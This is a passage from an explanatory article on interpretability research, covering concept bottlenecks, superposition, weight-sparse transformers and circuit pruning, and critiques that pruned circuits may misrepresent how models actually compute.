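The residual did behave as designed in another respect. Changing a concept affected the next word about twice as much as in a model with an unconstrained residual, and the effect was the same with the residual on or off. That is an improvement for anyone who wants to steer a model through its concepts, but a result at this scale is little evidence about models a thousand times larger.

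### Whether the names are right

Building a condition into a model's structure is more reliable than training the model to meet it. In a toy experiment, Barbiero and colleagues penalised a network for using anything besides its concepts. The network met this condition near the point where they applied the penalty but not elsewhere, while a network built in the form f(g(x)) met it everywhere.

Barbiero and colleagues also designed a network structure meant to make concepts match their names. It computes each concept score from pairs of examples that someone has ranked, such as a rounder object and a less round one. In another toy experiment, networks with this structure followed the given ranking better than networks without it. But the names can be no more accurate than the rankings, and the researchers' language models don't use this structure.

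The rankings come from labels, which developers often get from other AI models. Barbiero and colleagues tested three such models on a concept with an obvious right answer. They made copies of an image of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and tested which of two copies each model treated as redder. The models mostly disagreed with one another and were often wrong. Two of them, Moondream2 and Qwen2, sometimes changed their answer when the same two images appeared in the opposite order.

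Prototypes fixed the problem for Moondream2. Barbiero and colleagues made a set of reference images, sorted them by redness, and gave each test image the rank of the reference image closest to it in Moondream2's internal description. The resulting order was perfect, so the internal description contained information about redness that was missing from the model's answers. The method worked because they could sort the reference images by a known amount of red, which would be much harder for a concept such as "narrowing of the joint space".

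A concept bottleneck without a residual guarantees that the answer depends on the image only through the concept scores. To test whether the score called "red" measures redness and nothing else the second stage could use, researchers have to vary the redness alone, then vary everything except the redness.

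## Language models trained with few connections

A concept bottleneck shows how an answer depends on named scores, but the network that produces those scores is no easier to read. Some researchers have tried to make the network itself readable, mostly in small language models. They mainly do this by training the model with so few connections that a person can follow the ones that matter for a task.

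### Why ordinary transformers are hard to read

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. Each position in the list is a channel, and the model's layers read from the channels and add to them in sequence. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The layers between them, called MLPs, consist of neurons that each compute one number from a single token's channels. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, almost no weight is zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every channel. With 2,048 channels, a neuron can have up to 4,096 connections.

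Tracing these connections would be of limited use anyway, because, as noted earlier, a single number inside the model rarely stands for one thing. The usual explanation is superposition. The model has more things to keep track of than it has channels, so it gives each thing a pattern spread over several channels, and the patterns overlap. For example, two channels can keep track of three things with these invented patterns:

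| | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | 1 | 0 |
| Bracket | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Loop | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a quote, a neuron multiplies each channel by the quote's entry and adds the results. The sum is 1 for a quote and −0.5 for a bracket or a loop, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. The other two checks work the same way, so all three are exact as long as only one thing is present. If a quote and a bracket are both present, the checks for them each return only 0.5. Someone who looks only at the first channel sees it respond to all three.

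In 2022 Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage neurons from responding to several concepts by using the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each neuron's value by a fraction. The fractions add up to 1, and the largest values get most of that total. For example, values of 4, 1, 1 and 1 become about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that more neurons then responded to a single concept, and the model didn't get worse at predicting text.

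The method leaves small values rather than zeros, however, and Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) point out in *Sparse Transformer* that it can hide mixed neurons instead of removing them, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. Their own model, a five-layer transformer trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP and sets all but the 8 most active to zero at each token. Given a short description of a neuron, another language model could predict when it would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model. But the dense model predicted text equally well with only an eighth as many neurons.

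They then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined signals for body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. This shows that compressing a sparse layer into a smaller one produces superposition. It doesn't show that ordinary models are compressed versions of sparse ones, because here the sparse layer was trained first.

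Ordinary neurons may also be easier to interpret than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as the latents of sparse autoencoders do, although sparse autoencoders are also an imperfect tool.

### Setting almost every weight to zero

Limiting how many neurons are active still leaves each neuron connected to every channel. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI, limited the connections themselves in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Each training step works like this:

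1. Update every weight in the usual way, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed share of the weights, those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero.

A weight that was set to zero can become non-zero again if an update makes it large enough. The share of weights allowed to be non-zero starts at 100% and usually falls to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up non-zero. The team also allows only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero.

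The limit favors keeping each concept in one place. If a concept occupies 50 channels, every neuron that uses it needs 50 of the few connections available. The limit does not apply to one part of the model, a full table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current one. The table has about 4 million entries, but each is easy to interpret.

### How to find and measure a circuit

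Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quote that opened it. Another is to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performs it. A node in a circuit is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes a channel, and an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. A pruning procedure learns which nodes to delete by minimising the error on the task plus a penalty for every node it keeps. It freezes each deleted node at its average value over the training data. The target is a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They measure interpretability by the geometric mean of the number of edges in these circuits, and fewer edges count as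 more interpretable.

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that had learned Python equally well. Part of this gap arises because circuit size is measured by counting edges. If a circuit keeps ten channels and ten neurons that take input from them, a dense model has 100 edges between the two groups, while a sparse model may have ten.

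Two tests check whether a circuit matters. The sufficiency test freezes everything outside the circuit and checks whether the model can still do the task. Every circuit passes, because pruning selects for circuits that do. The necessity test freezes only the circuit. This made the model much worse at the task, so the rest of the network didn't contain a good substitute.

### A circuit that closes strings

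Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening token. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
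2. At the end of the string, an attention head looks for the token where the detector was active and copies the recorded type. A positive value favours a closing double quote, and a negative value favours a single one.

The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections do nothing for this task. When the team checked the nodes on the rest of the training data, only some had a single meaning.

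### A circuit that predicted its own failures

The bracket-counting circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Every opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and the model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A second head turns the average into a yes-or-no signal. The signal is on only when the average is high enough, and the model then writes two closing brackets.

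An average is a poor way to count open brackets because it falls as the text gets longer. After ten tokens, a flat list with one open bracket gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2. After 40 tokens, the nested list gives only 0.05, less than the short flat list. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with only one bracket. They also predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list with two.

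Both predictions were right, and the failure on long lists appeared in the complete model as well as the pruned circuit. This is stronger evidence than the ablation tests because the examples were unlike those used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same method, though small models could fail on long lists for other reasons.

The account is incomplete. The team simplified this circuit by removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. The six channels they describe have 283 edges, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

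### What the sparsity costs

For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improves both, because there are more possible connections to select from during training. Training on more text improves the predictions but generally enlarges the circuits.

Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes this as a challenge.

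Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, to train and to run. One reason is that graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered non-zero weights don't form. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on anything else. The team expects to reduce the extra computing but not eliminate it, and thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

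Limiting active neurons may be cheaper than limiting connections. Across 35 small models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons relative to the number of channels, and K is how many may be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLPs 2.3 times wider cancels this. They see a path to larger interpretable models, but all 35 had five layers and learned only from children's stories.

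### Ways back to ordinary models

A researcher from the OpenAI team writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a special model is a downside of the approach, but one they accept because it makes the circuits so clean. Gao and colleagues would prefer to learn about existing models, and they tried to do this with bridges.

A bridge translates between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one. The team trains the sparse model and its bridges together, with one bridge before each attention layer and each MLP. The bridges must translate accurately in both directions, and the predictions must stay close to the dense model's when one model processes the text up to some layer and the other takes over.

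They tested this on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they found the channel that records the type of quote and changed it from double to single. They then translated this change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second edit, meant to make the dense model treat a return statement as the start of a loop, had a weaker effect. These edits show that the dense model uses information at the translated location, but not that it processes the information through the same circuit.

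*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a trained model sparse without using a second model. The method approximates each weight matrix by the product of two matrices that contain many zeros. Each unit between the two matrices then connects to few input and output channels. The researchers did this to every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, and retrained the non-zero weights. The resulting model predicted text as well as a sparse model they had trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights. Their method used 21 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch, but the smaller figure excludes the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. In larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, they replaced only one matrix, so they haven't shown that replacing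 every matrix works at that size.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a single weight has one describable use across all of a model's training data. Their test has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
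2. Show these to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters.
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies. This should undo at least 75% of the damage.
4. Restore it only where the rule doesn't apply. This should undo at most 25%.

A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of all tokens. One weight in OpenAI's sparse model passed with the rule that the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight on those tokens undid all the damage, while restoring it on other tokens undid none.

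They tested that model, an ordinary small model called Pythia-70m, and a sparse and a dense model of the same design. The last two came from Drori (2026), who trained them on simple stories for *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, across ten new samples |
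|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's pair gives the fairest comparison, and there the sparse model did about six times better on the strictest measure. The abstract's range of 12% to 31% for sparse models matches none of these columns. The absolute rates vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stays the same.

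Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of the parameters in sparse models have explanations, but this majority includes weights that are zero. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and 15% of the rest pass the test, 99.15% of all its weights count as "interpretable", though 85% of the nonzero weights remain unexplained. Some of these may have a function that a rule about nearby tokens can't express. The explanation of a weight that passes describes when the weight matters but doesn't cover what it computes.

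### Whether a small circuit is an understood one

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and one of their experiments shows why. A node is easier to explain if it is either on or off, so they forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values and measured how much worse the model did. The results were noisy, but performance generally dropped less when the model had more non-zero weights. Having fewer non-zero weights therefore made the circuits smaller but their nodes harder to describe.

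Drori mostly reproduced the smaller circuits when counting nodes instead of edges, so the way of counting can't explain the whole advantage. But he found a more serious problem when he pruned a model for a nonsense task, writing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", took about ten nodes.

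Pruning can produce such results because deleting a node changes the computation. Suppose four nodes add 2, 1, −1 and −2 to the score for "is". In the full model their contributions cancel out, but deleting the last two nodes leaves a preference of 3 for "is" that the full model doesn't have. One reader of Drori's post proposes deleting random or deliberately awkward sets of nodes, so that pruning can't rely on a convenient cancellation.

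Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second method. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs almost always failed when the genders matched. Someone who ran the pruning once could have found a small, readable circuit and drawn the wrong conclusion about the model.

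Drori attributes the problem to the pruning rather than the sparse training. He also set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages. He thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for choosing a pronoun would have needed about 100 nodes. His results therefore don't carry over directly to OpenAI's circuits. They cast more doubt on the 16-fold figure than on the bracket circuit, because the figure relies on automatic pruning across all the tasks, while the bracket circuit correctly predicted how the full model would fail.

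Circuits can also fail the necessity test. In the sparse model that Yan and colleagues trained, removing the circuits for two of four tasks hardly hurt performance or even improved it. However, only about 68% of that model's weights were zero, so the result is weak evidence about models with one non-zero weight in a thousand.

Gao and colleagues take a stricter test from earlier work. It involves replacing each supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it had on other inputs, and swapping values that supposedly mean the same thing. They write that their circuits don't fully pass this test.

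Even a perfectly faithful circuit explains only one task, and 20 circuits for choosing between pairs of tokens explain a small part of what a Python model does. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in more capable models to require extremely large circuits, which people may need automated help to read. They also accept that some of this behaviour may have no simple description. Suzuki and Wang's argument about explanation length would lead us to expect this if no short program can write good text.
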